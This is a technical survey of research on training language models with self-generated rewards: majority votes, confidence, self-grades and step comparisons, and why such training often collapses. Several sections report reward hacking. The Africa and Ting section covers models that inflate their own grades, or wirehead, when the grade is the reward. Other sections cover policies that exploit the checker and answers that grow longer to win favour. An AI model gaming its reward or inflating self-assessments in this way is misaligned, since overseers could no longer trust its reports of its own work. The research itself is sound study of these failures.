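The two bodies of evidence are consistent if models write harmful answers for different reasons. A model trained only to be helpful may comply with a request that it would readily call harmful. Self-judgement can correct that, but not an answer that the model doesn't recognise as harmful in any context. Safety training based on self-reward should therefore remove the recognisable harms first. The harmful answers that remain after several rounds are more likely to be ones the model can't recognise, so its average accuracy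 at judging safety at the start of training may be a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

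## When does training on a model's own confidence or majority vote help, and when does it collapse?

Safety judgments have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model trained on its own verdicts is improving or only becoming more confident. In mathematics, researchers can check this by training a model on its own votes or confidence and using the correct answers only to measure its accuracy. In many of these experiments, self-reward works about as well as true labels at first, but then the model's accuracy collapses.

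### How votes sharpen a model's answers

Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem end in one answer, and the other 60% end in various others. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is b times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The ideal policy under this trade-off multiplies each response's old probability by e^(reward/b) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, responses with the leading answer grow by a factor of e^(1/b) before rescaling, and the others stay as they were. If p is the leading answer's share, its new share is therefore

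p′ = p × e^(1/b) / (p × e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

With b = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each newly trained model becomes the reference for the next round, so the share rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. A penalty tied permanently to the original model would keep the ideal share at 0.64.

The formula is the same whether or not the leading answer is right. If the leading answer is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 93% in three rounds. If it is wrong, and the correct answer began with 30% of the attempts, accuracy falls to about 3.5%. This process is called sharpening because it makes the model give the answer it already favored more often.

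He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share converges to 1 if the same answer leads in every round and every update raises its share by more than some minimum amount. The gap between its share and 1 then shrinks geometrically. It would shrink by a factor of e^(−1/b) per round if every round reached the ideal policy, but real training takes one small step per round and moves more slowly. The final model still writes varied solutions, in their original proportions, but they all end in the same answer.

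To test the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, exceeded 98% after 50 steps, and stayed in the lead throughout. The paper's ordinary training runs used only eight attempts per vote. An answer with a 7% share will often be missing from eight attempts, so the first assumption is much less secure on hard problems than this test suggests.

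### Early gains and later collapse

The paper's main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from 2025, on about 17,000 competition problems. Early in training, using majority votes as the reward matched or beat using true labels on three sets of contest problems. With further training, the self-reward kept rising while reward accuracy and contest scores fell. The paper also tested five kinds of self-reward while varying four settings, including the size of the penalty and the number of attempts per vote, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

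Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same rise and fall with a larger Qwen model. On the same problem collection, its accuracy on held-out contests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that true labels eventually reached. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Majority voting gives full reward to a model that answers "1" every time, because all its answers match.

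The five self-rewards tested by He and colleagues failed in three ways. With majority votes and self-certainty, accuracy fell gradually. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens drove the model towards very short answers, because each extra token can only lower the product. Two rewards that average over tokens, including the average log-probability used for the jacket problem, led to repetition. Models predict repeated text with high confidence, so repetition raises an answer's average.

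The failures also depend on the task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards. All four average over tokens, which He and colleagues had suggested would reduce the pressure towards short answers. Yet the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 in 100 steps. When the model was trained with real test results, the average was still about 5,300 tokens.

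In programming, training on the model's own confidence helped at first. One confidence reward reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that training on real tests reached at step 100. But with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. Training had made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence became less useful for telling which ones worked.

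Jin and colleagues also tried to repair the models by training them on real tests for 40 more steps. A model that had first trained on self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1%, about the same as one that had used real tests from the start. A model that had trained on self-certainty for 105 steps reached only 12.0%. A short period of self-certainty training therefore did no lasting harm and gave no lasting advantage.

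He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only increased the probability of the answer the model already gave.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on wrong majority votes can still improve a model, which suggests that training does more than sharpen the model's existing answer to each problem. He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because a confident majority of its answers was wrong. After 100 steps, the votes were wrong on all 32 problems, but the model's scores on two sets of contest problems had improved.

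Part of the explanation is that a wrong majority vote still gives many answers the correct reward, which *TRUER* (2026) calls the "lucky hit" effect. Suppose 15% of attempts give the wrong answer that wins the vote, 10% give the correct answer, and the other 75% are scattered over other wrong answers. The scattered answers correctly get 0, so the reward is wrong for only 25% of attempts. If the winning wrong answer grows to 90% of attempts and the correct one shrinks to 5%, the reward is wrong for 95%. A wrong vote therefore does more damage as the model's attempts concentrate on one answer.

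Some training methods weaken this protection. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the average reward for a problem from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a share f of the attempts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded attempt has a weight of √((1 − f)/f) in the update. That is about 2.4 when f is 15%, but only 0.33 when f is 90%. A few attempts that happen to agree on a wrong answer can therefore have an outsized effect, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out. Its remedy is to reward the most common answer only when that answer has a large share of the attempts and a clear lead.

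Part of the explanation is that a problem's own label has little influence on what the model learns about that problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 problems. Each training step adds up the weight changes from every problem's rewards. Because all problems share the same weights, the rewards for one problem also change the model's answers to the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

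In the first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems with a usable training signal. To a first approximation, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the contributions from the rest of the batch outweighed those from their own wrong labels. The 25 single-problem runs looked so different because they had no other problems in the batch to offset a wrong label.

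The outvoting works only if the errors point in different directions. Correct labels have something in common, such as rewarding careful reasoning, so their pushes partly add up. Errors specific to one problem mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues derive a formula for the part of the update that points the wrong way, relative to the part that true labels would give:

(misdirection)² = ε × r² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_error] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_true]

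Here B is the number of problems in the batch, ε is the share with wrong votes, and r is the typical size of an error relative to a true push. One ρ measures how closely the errors align with one another, and the other, ρ_true, measures the same for the true pushes. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, r is 1, and ρ_true is 0.022, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, misdirection is 21% with 256 problems and 6% with 4,096. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true pushes, misdirection is 35% with 256 problems and 30% with 4,096, and no batch size brings it below 30%.

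A second experiment separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers started with true labels for a smaller Qwen model's answers and flipped some, either at random or by a rule based on answer length. They estimated how well the resulting update would agree with the update from the true labels in a very large batch. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means a push away from the truth. Values slightly above 1 reflect estimation error.

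| Labels flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes gave the wrong reward for 7.5% of these answers and had an agreement of 0.997. Self-certainty, which favours confident answers on every problem, had an agreement of 0.90.

Safety self-judgements may look more like the right-hand column. A judge that rates any response as safe if it opens with an apology, or that misses harm in a story, makes the same mistake on many prompts, and larger batches would not remove this error. Nobody has measured this alignment for STAIR's ratings, but it could matter more than their average accuracy.

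The cancellation also doesn't make votes as effective as true labels over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps with each reward, then tested it on 500 held-out problems, taking the majority answer from 64 attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on true labels. Training on votes did correct some errors: of 66 difficult problems where the model's majority answer was originally wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance. The runs were too short to show the later collapse.

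### Why more problems can cause a collapse

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on majority votes collapsed when the problem set was large, although more data normally makes training safer. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the self-reward rose while true performance fell. Across three repeats, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

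They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32. This fits the suggestion, but it doesn't explain why training on a larger set should lead the model to give the same answer to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. In his simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−". The model's leaning on problem i, measured in log-odds, is

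z_i = u_i + λv

The number u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a real model, v might stand for a habit such as favouring a certain number, and λ sets how strongly that habit affects each answer. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training, but training on any problem updates v.

At first the pushes on v nearly cancel, because some problems lean towards "+" and others towards "−". Random sampling then tips v slightly to one side, say towards "+". With votes of three attempts, the average push from a problem that answers "+" with probability p is

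p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push gets stronger as p rises from 50% to 79% and weaker after that. While most problems are still undecided, a small shift towards "+" therefore strengthens the problems that lean that way and weakens the others, so the shift grows. It stops growing once the problems have settled on their own answers. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the shared habit has more time to take over. Ding calculates that this happens above roughly

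N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial random shift. G is larger when the model starts out less certain, and it reaches zero at 79% certainty, beyond which the simplified model never collapses.

In one simulation, Ding set λ to 0.1, and each problem's leading answer started with a 62% share. That answer was correct for 80% of the problems. The threshold was about 536 problems. With fewer problems, the model became more certain and kept most of its accuracy. With more, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. The threshold is close to the 512 problems of He and colleagues only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model.

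Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network that compared sums of digits. A version built so that it could not have an overall bias toward one answer never collapsed, and restoring such a bias brought the collapse back. Forcing the network to keep its two answers balanced prevented it from always giving the same one, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network divided the problems by a pattern unrelated to the task. Predictions made from the network before it was trained on votes matched the outcome in 71% of cases. They ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often collapse would occur.

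Wilson and colleagues may have found an early sign of a shared error. Over nine training steps, the errors from different steps had an average alignment of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.4 for true labels. The errors almost cancelled, but they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. It is still unclear whether this small shared part grows enough to cause the collapse.

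Because of the effect of size, majority votes are most promising for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the problems it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained on 40 contest problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on a different contest improved too. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee correct answers to the training problems, as the 32 wrongly labelled problems showed. Jin and colleagues found less protection against collapse in programming. When they trained on 279 problems, responses became drastically shorter after about 70 steps, and with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems dropped from 16% to 10%.

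### Can a second model break the loop?

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025, ICML 2026), Tan, Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to rewards that follow the model's confidence too closely. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, they varied the amount and direction of error separately. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. As training went on, the errors in majority votes and related self-rewards drifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

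Their remedy trains two models together. Each model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the pooled answers determine the reward. When agreement is strong, the reward is close to an ordinary majority vote. When agreement is weak, each answer gets partial credit in proportion to its share of the pool, so a correct minority answer can still receive some reward. The method also trains on fewer copies of the most common answer when agreement is weak. It then merges the weights of the two models into one.

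They compared this with several other rewards, including *Co-rewarding*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, which takes its votes from answers to a reworded version of the question or from a slowly changing copy of the model. All runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same 17,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for a single attempt, then the average chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

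| Training reward | One attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| *Co-rewarding* | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The two-model reward beat the best earlier self-reward by 2.2 points and scored 1.4 points below training with true labels. The paper reports these gaps as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%. The method's gain over the starting model was 89% of the gain from training with true labels.

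The last column shows that sharpening with any of the self-rewards in the table made a set of eight attempts less likely to contain a correct answer, which single-attempt accuracy does not measure. Training on votes can therefore leave less to gain from selecting among attempts at test time. The two-model method reduced the drop in eight-attempt success but did not eliminate it.

Merging weights also can't correct errors that both models share, and they are likely to share many because merging generally requires closely related models. A separate verifier can instead be trained on the votes and used to filter them, but *TRUER* warns that it can learn the wrong consensus along with the right one. STAIR's process reward model has the same weakness. *TRUER* trains a correcting model in advance and freezes it, so that the policy's errors during training can't spread to it. How well it corrects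 then depends on whether what it learned earlier still applies to the new problems.

### What the theoretical guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. With its log-probability reward and a penalty strength b of 1, the ideal update squares each response's probability and rescales the results, so the most likely response gains probability, as it does with a majority vote. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

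The paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n training examples in each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

κ measures how unsure the starting model is, as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite response. The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on κ, and the second shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The whole bound falls in proportion to 1/√n. The paper concludes that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start, and it proves that a single round can't do so reliably when κ is large compared with n.

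The result depends on four assumptions. The class of models in use must contain the ideal policy for each update. The favourite response must have a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round, and it must beat the runner-up by a log-probability gap of at least γ. The penalty for moving away from the current model must be small, at most on the order of 1/√n.

The assumption about c also covers the starting model, so κ can never be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and additional rounds can at most halve the bound. In the formula, the influence of a poor start fades with more rounds, but the assumptions rule out any start poor enough for this to matter much.

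For long responses, c is also extremely small. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of less than one in 100 billion. Unless γ is large, the bound then rules nothing out until each round has something like 100 billion examples. The bound is more informative for short answers, where the model's favourite answer can have a substantial probability.

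Even where the bound is useful, it concerns the model's confidence in its own top-ranked response, not whether that response is correct. A model that settles on a wrong answer with complete certainty still meets the guarantee. The theorem is therefore compatible with the collapses seen in experiments, and its "success" is the same sharpening that He and colleagues describe.

### Checking whether confidence tracks correctness

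Because sharpening strengthens whatever the model favours, a developer needs to know how often the model's confident answers are right. He et al. propose a short trial run that measures this indirectly. They train a model on majority votes with settings that speed up the collapse, and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. In seven models from three families, this happened after 14 to 195 steps. Models that took longer to reach this point tended to gain more from later training on true labels. The full training runs used 5.6 times as many tokens as the trials.

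The paper lists this test as needing no labels, but it defines reward accuracy as agreement with the true reward, so someone must have the correct answers to know when the collapse occurs. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that developers generally can't identify systematic errors in votes without outside supervision.

A developer can check this more directly with a small labelled sample, by having the model vote on a few hundred problems, grouping them by the size of the majority, and counting how many majority answers are correct in each group. If a group has 50 problems and 90% of its majority answers are correct, the standard error is about four percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether confidence usually indicates a correct answer. The sample needs to include difficult problems, because *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that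 the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

Training changes how confidence relates to correctness, so checking once beforehand isn't enough. Shafayat and colleagues recommend setting aside a small labelled set and stopping when accuracy on it peaks. The same set can reveal whether the confident mistakes share a cause, such as misreading a type of question or preferring short answers, in which case a larger batch won't cancel them out.

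## What happens when the reward is a grade the model writes for itself?

Unlike confidence and majority votes, which are by-products of how a model answers, a written self-grade is a separate judgement, so a model can in principle give a low grade to an answer it wrote with confidence. But training keeps changing the weights that produce the judgement, so a 4 out of 5 may not mean the same thing in the third round as in the first. The guarantee in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* doesn't cover written grades, because the reward there is the log-probability of the answer. The evidence on written grades comes from experiments, many on models with seven or eight billion parameters.

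### Judging ability in the first self-rewarding model

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model trained on its own grades would become a better judge as well as a better writer, and so supply itself with better training data each round. They tested this on responses that people had already ranked, with an average of 2.85 responses per prompt:

| Stage of training | Pairs ranked in the same order as by people | Responses graded 5 out of 5 that people ranked first |
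|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| Judging examples added | 78.7% | 41.5% |
| After one self-rewarded round | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| After two self-rewarded rounds | 81.7% | 43.2% |

Most of the judge's improvement came before any self-reward. To make the judging examples, the researchers had a model grade human-ranked responses and kept the gradings that reproduced the human order. Training on these 1,630 examples accounts for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained in agreement with human rankings on pairs of responses. The two self-rewarded rounds did not make the judge worse, but they added only 3.0 points, and chance could explain much of that because only 541 examples were held back for testing.

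The last column is less encouraging, because a perfect grade raised the odds of a top response only modestly. With 2.85 responses per prompt, about 35% of all responses are already someone's first choice. The wording of the grading prompt also mattered a great deal. The first model's accuracy on pairs was 65.1% when the prompt listed five points to add up, but 26.6% when it described five levels of quality. The lower figure is worse than guessing, probably because tied grades counted as failures.

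Inflating every grade equally would do no harm in this system, because the preference pairs depend only on the order of the grades. But the scale stops at 5, so more responses tie as grades bunch near the top, and the system discards tied pairs.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found this kind of drift in a method where the model also compares its own judgements and trains on the ones it prefers. After the first round, the model nearly always preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score, and its scores moved towards the top of the scale. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the method's judgements still agreed with GPT-4 and with people better than those of plain self-rewarding did, although the gains slowed in later rounds. Using an outside judge, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, instead of self-grades gave a lower win rate after one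 round (24.63% against 27.85%), perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

### Longer answers and a judge near chance

A model can also grade its longer responses higher. The average response length of the model that Yuan and colleagues trained more than doubled over the two self-rewarded rounds, and they acknowledged that this might have contributed to its higher win rates.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of plain self-rewarding on two versions of Mistral-7B. For the version that already followed instructions well, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the average response grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. The win rate corrected for length rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% over the next two.

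The researchers looked for the cause by comparing two judgements from the same model. One is the written grade. The other is implicit in DPO and ranks higher whichever response has gained more probability in the trained model relative to the reference model.

For the weaker version of Mistral-7B, the written grades and the implied preferences conflicted on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs over the three rounds. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response, this model's written judgements were right only about 50% of the time, compared with about 60% for the stronger version. A judge that guesses will disagree with any independent judge half the time, however good the other one is, so the conflict may reflect the quality of the written grades more than that of the implied preferences.

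The judgements also conflicted on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the implied preference usually matches the label, which came from the previous round's written grades. The new model's written grades therefore contradicted about half of the labels it had just learned from. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some of these reversals were improvements, but a judge that graded almost at random would reverse about as many labels without being any better.

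Their remedy penalises conflict between the two judgements during training and uses only the pairs on which the judgements agree. It also averages the written judgement over four prompts and penalises length. After three rounds, the weaker model's length-corrected win rate was 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for plain self-rewarding and 15.9% for training with an outside reward model.

Agreement helps most when both judges are better than chance and make different mistakes. If one is right on 60% of pairs and the other on 70%, and their errors are independent, they are right on 78% of the pairs on which they agree. If the first is only guessing, the figure is 70%, the same as for the second judge alone. If both prefer long answers, they will agree on the long answer, and their agreement won't reveal the bias.

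### Discounting preferences that change between rounds

A model's judgement can also be compared with its own earlier judgement. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, had the model from the previous round rank the same five responses as the current model. Five responses form ten pairs. If the two models order seven of them the same way, the consistency C is 0.7. The method averages C over all prompts and uses it to weaken the training:

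loss = C × DPO loss(better, worse) + (1 − C) × DPO loss(worse, better)

The second term is the same training pair with its label reversed. When C is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO, which keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty that the labelled winner is better. When C is 0.7, the loss is lowest if the model gives the winner a 70% chance of being better, and at 0.5 the model learns no preference.

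Because C is an average, the main version of CREAM discounts every pair by the same amount, regardless of how doubtful each one is. A version with a separate C for each prompt did worse, reaching 82.2% after two rounds, compared with 83.4% for the main version. The researchers argue that the average is a less noisy estimate.

CREAM's main reward is also not a written grade. Wang and colleagues found that models of this size wrote poor grades, so they used the preference implied by DPO and tested written grades separately. The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, everyday reasoning and mathematics:

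| Self-rewarded rounds | Written grades | Written grades with CREAM | Implied preference | Implied preference with CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Plain written grades made the model worse from the first round. Discounting them prevented this but barely improved on the starting accuracy. With implied preferences, plain self-reward helped for one round and then deteriorated badly. CREAM peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and lost about a point over the next two.

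CREAM can discount an error only if the error makes the rankings unstable. A judge that prefers longer responses in every round would still have a C close to 1, and CREAM would train on its mistakes at almost full strength. In practice, the rankings were at most 70% accurate. On the weaker Llama-2, CREAM raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points in two rounds, while an outside reward model that had help from the benchmarks' correct answers raised it by 10. On Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside reward model. Consistency seems to be a useful guide when the model is already right most of the time, much as confidence is in mathematics.

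### Comparing steps instead of scoring solutions

Yuan and colleagues' model improved little in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* attributes this partly to the difficulty of giving a long solution a numerical score. In the jacket problem, a judge scoring the whole solution has to find the mistaken step, which takes 10% of $80, and decide how many points to deduct for it. A judge comparing two possible third steps, 10% of $60 and 10% of $80, only has to decide which is better.

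A model judges more consistently when it compares two solutions side by side than when it scores each one separately. If it is strict in one grading and lenient in the next, a flawed solution can get a higher score than a sound one. In a side-by-side comparison, the strictness affects both solutions equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Comparing two steps that continue the same partial solution also leaves less to judge, because everything before them is identical.

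With GPT-4o as the judge, comparisons of steps agreed with people 88% of the time, while scores for whole solutions agreed 32% of the time. The comparisons were also more consistent, at 84% against 72%. Some of the gap in agreement comes from the format, because a random choice between two steps agrees with a person half the time, while a random score from 0 to 5 would match a person's exact score about one time in six. If agreement here means an exact match, comparisons still achieved 76% of the possible improvement over guessing, against 18% for scores. But the test changed both the form of the judgement and the amount of text judged, so it can't show which mattered more.

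In training, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares every candidate with the others. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution, and it forms a preference pair with the candidate that won least. If all six tie, the search goes back a step. The researchers ran three self-rewarded rounds on two Qwen2.5-Math models and compared them with self-grading of whole answers. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, of which two are very small, with 30 and 40 questions, so the last column leaves those out:

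| Model and reward | Average before | Average after | Change | Change on the four larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-answer grades | 51.9% | 53.1% | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3% | 55.7% | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| 72B, whole-answer grades | 57.1% | 55.8% | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9% | 60.6% | +4.7 | +1.3 |

The drop for the 72B model trained on whole-answer grades amounts to three questions on the two small contests, so whole-answer grading is better described here as nearly useless than as harmful. Step comparisons helped both models, though by less than the overall averages suggest. When the trained 72B model also used its own comparisons at test time to choose the best of six candidates for each step, its average rose from 60.6% to 62.4%.

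This judge relied on outside supervision. To create its first training examples, the researchers trained a process reward model on OpenAI's 800,000 human step labels, used it to find good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgements. They kept a pair of steps only if o1 agreed with the process reward model and gave the same verdict with the steps in either order. Training on about 4,200 such examples raised the 7B model's accuracy at judging steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and the 72B model's from 73.4% to 95.6%. Both figures stayed within about a point of those levels over the three self-rewarded rounds that followed.

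As with Yuan and colleagues' model, outside labels supplied nearly all of the judging ability, and self-reward mostly preserved it. The test examples came from the same pipeline as those labels, so the accuracy figures measure how well the judge agrees with the labels' source. The system scores its own outputs in use, but its development relied on a human-trained process reward model.

### When inflating the grade pays

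In all of these systems, the model earns a reward for an answer, and the grade only helps to choose the answer. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a more direct setup where the model writes an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. Wireheading means raising a reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes.

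Their proof compares two strategies. It assumes that a grade of 1 is always available and always pays 1, and that an honest attempt pays at most r on average, where r is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A model that always gives itself full marks earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

A model that makes one honest attempt and then does as well as possible earns at most

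r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns an average grade of 0.2, the model gives up at least 0.8 in reward with each honest attempt. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so once the model has learned to inflate its grades, it gains nothing by answering well. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it only describes the best possible strategy. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds that strategy.

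Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the reward was the grade the model gave its own output. In another, the model wrote a grade in response to the same prompt, but the reward was the true score. In the third, the reward was the true score and the model did not grade itself.

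When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. When the true score was the reward instead, the true score reached about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and near zero or negative otherwise. On arithmetic, grades were inflated only when they were the reward, and Mistral still got about 75% of the answers right while inflating its grades.

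The gap of 0.55 may overstate the models' natural overconfidence. The true score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so an accurate grade could be much higher. The difference between 0.55 and 0.92 is better evidence of inflation, since both conditions used the same prompt and measure. The experiments used only 100 examples per task, and larger models might behave differently.

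The incentive to write high grades is weaker in the method of Yuan and colleagues, and in STAIR. Both train on preference pairs made of answers or steps, so training does not directly make a high grade more likely. But if the judge wrongly grades one answer above another, training still makes that answer more likely, and the growth in length suggests that this happens. For a developer, the greater risk in such systems is therefore that the model learns to write whatever it already overrates, rather than that it learns to write "5".

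### Why self-checking worked in Countdown

He and colleagues tested written verdicts on Countdown, a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. To make 82 from 3, 7 and 25, it might have to try many combinations before finding 25 × 3 + 7, but checking that expression takes two short calculations.

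He and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 4,000 such problems. After writing a solution, the model answered a separate prompt asking whether it was correct, and the verdict became the reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped, which the researchers attribute to the policy exploiting weaknesses in the checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models ended with higher accuracy on new problems than models trained on a confidence reward.

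The policy can learn from a judge whose accuracy is only a little above 0.5 if the judge accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of wrong ones. Suppose 20% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70% of those and 45% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is only 58%, but a correct solution is more likely than a wrong one to earn a reward, so training on average favours correct solutions. As more solutions become correct, the same judge's accuracy rises.

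Because checking is easy, the model can base its verdict on something other than its opinion of its own work. A model that has become very confident in a wrong expression can still calculate the expression's value and find that it misses the target. He et al. therefore class this reward as external, along with program checks, although it is still a self-reward under the definition used here because the same model gives the verdict. The check can still fail if the judge miscalculates or doesn't follow its instructions. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

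Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because single-digit arithmetic is even easier to check, and Africa and Ting's models still inflated their grades on it. Their training reinforced the grade along with the answer. In Countdown, the grade came from a separate prompt and training appears to have reinforced only the solution, so the model could not get a higher reward just by learning to approve everything. No experiment has yet separated the effect of easy checking from the effect of reinforcing the grade, for example by running Countdown with the grade reinforced too.

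STAIR has only one of the two advantages. Its training doesn't reinforce the safety verdict, but if the model misreads a disguised request, it can't catch the mistake by doing a calculation.

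## Do strong reasoning models judge their own steps better than a trained process reward model?

Checking a Countdown answer takes two short calculations, but checking a step in a competition proof can take as much thought as writing it. Reasoning models can do this harder checking because they reason at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this training also makes a model a good judge of reasoning, so a separate process reward model adds little. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025 whose training used no step labels.

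### Finding the first wrong step

Their main evidence comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 worked solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, a judge must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. For the failed jacket solution, the correct answer is step 3. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors. The benchmark kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed on it, and dropped about 30%.

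The benchmark's score is

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound. (The usual F1 score combines precision and recall instead.) A judge that passes everything has a b of 100% and an a of zero, so its F1 is zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The table averages each figure over the benchmark's four problem sets:

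| Judge | F1 | First error found | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 82% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 71% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 63% | 89% |
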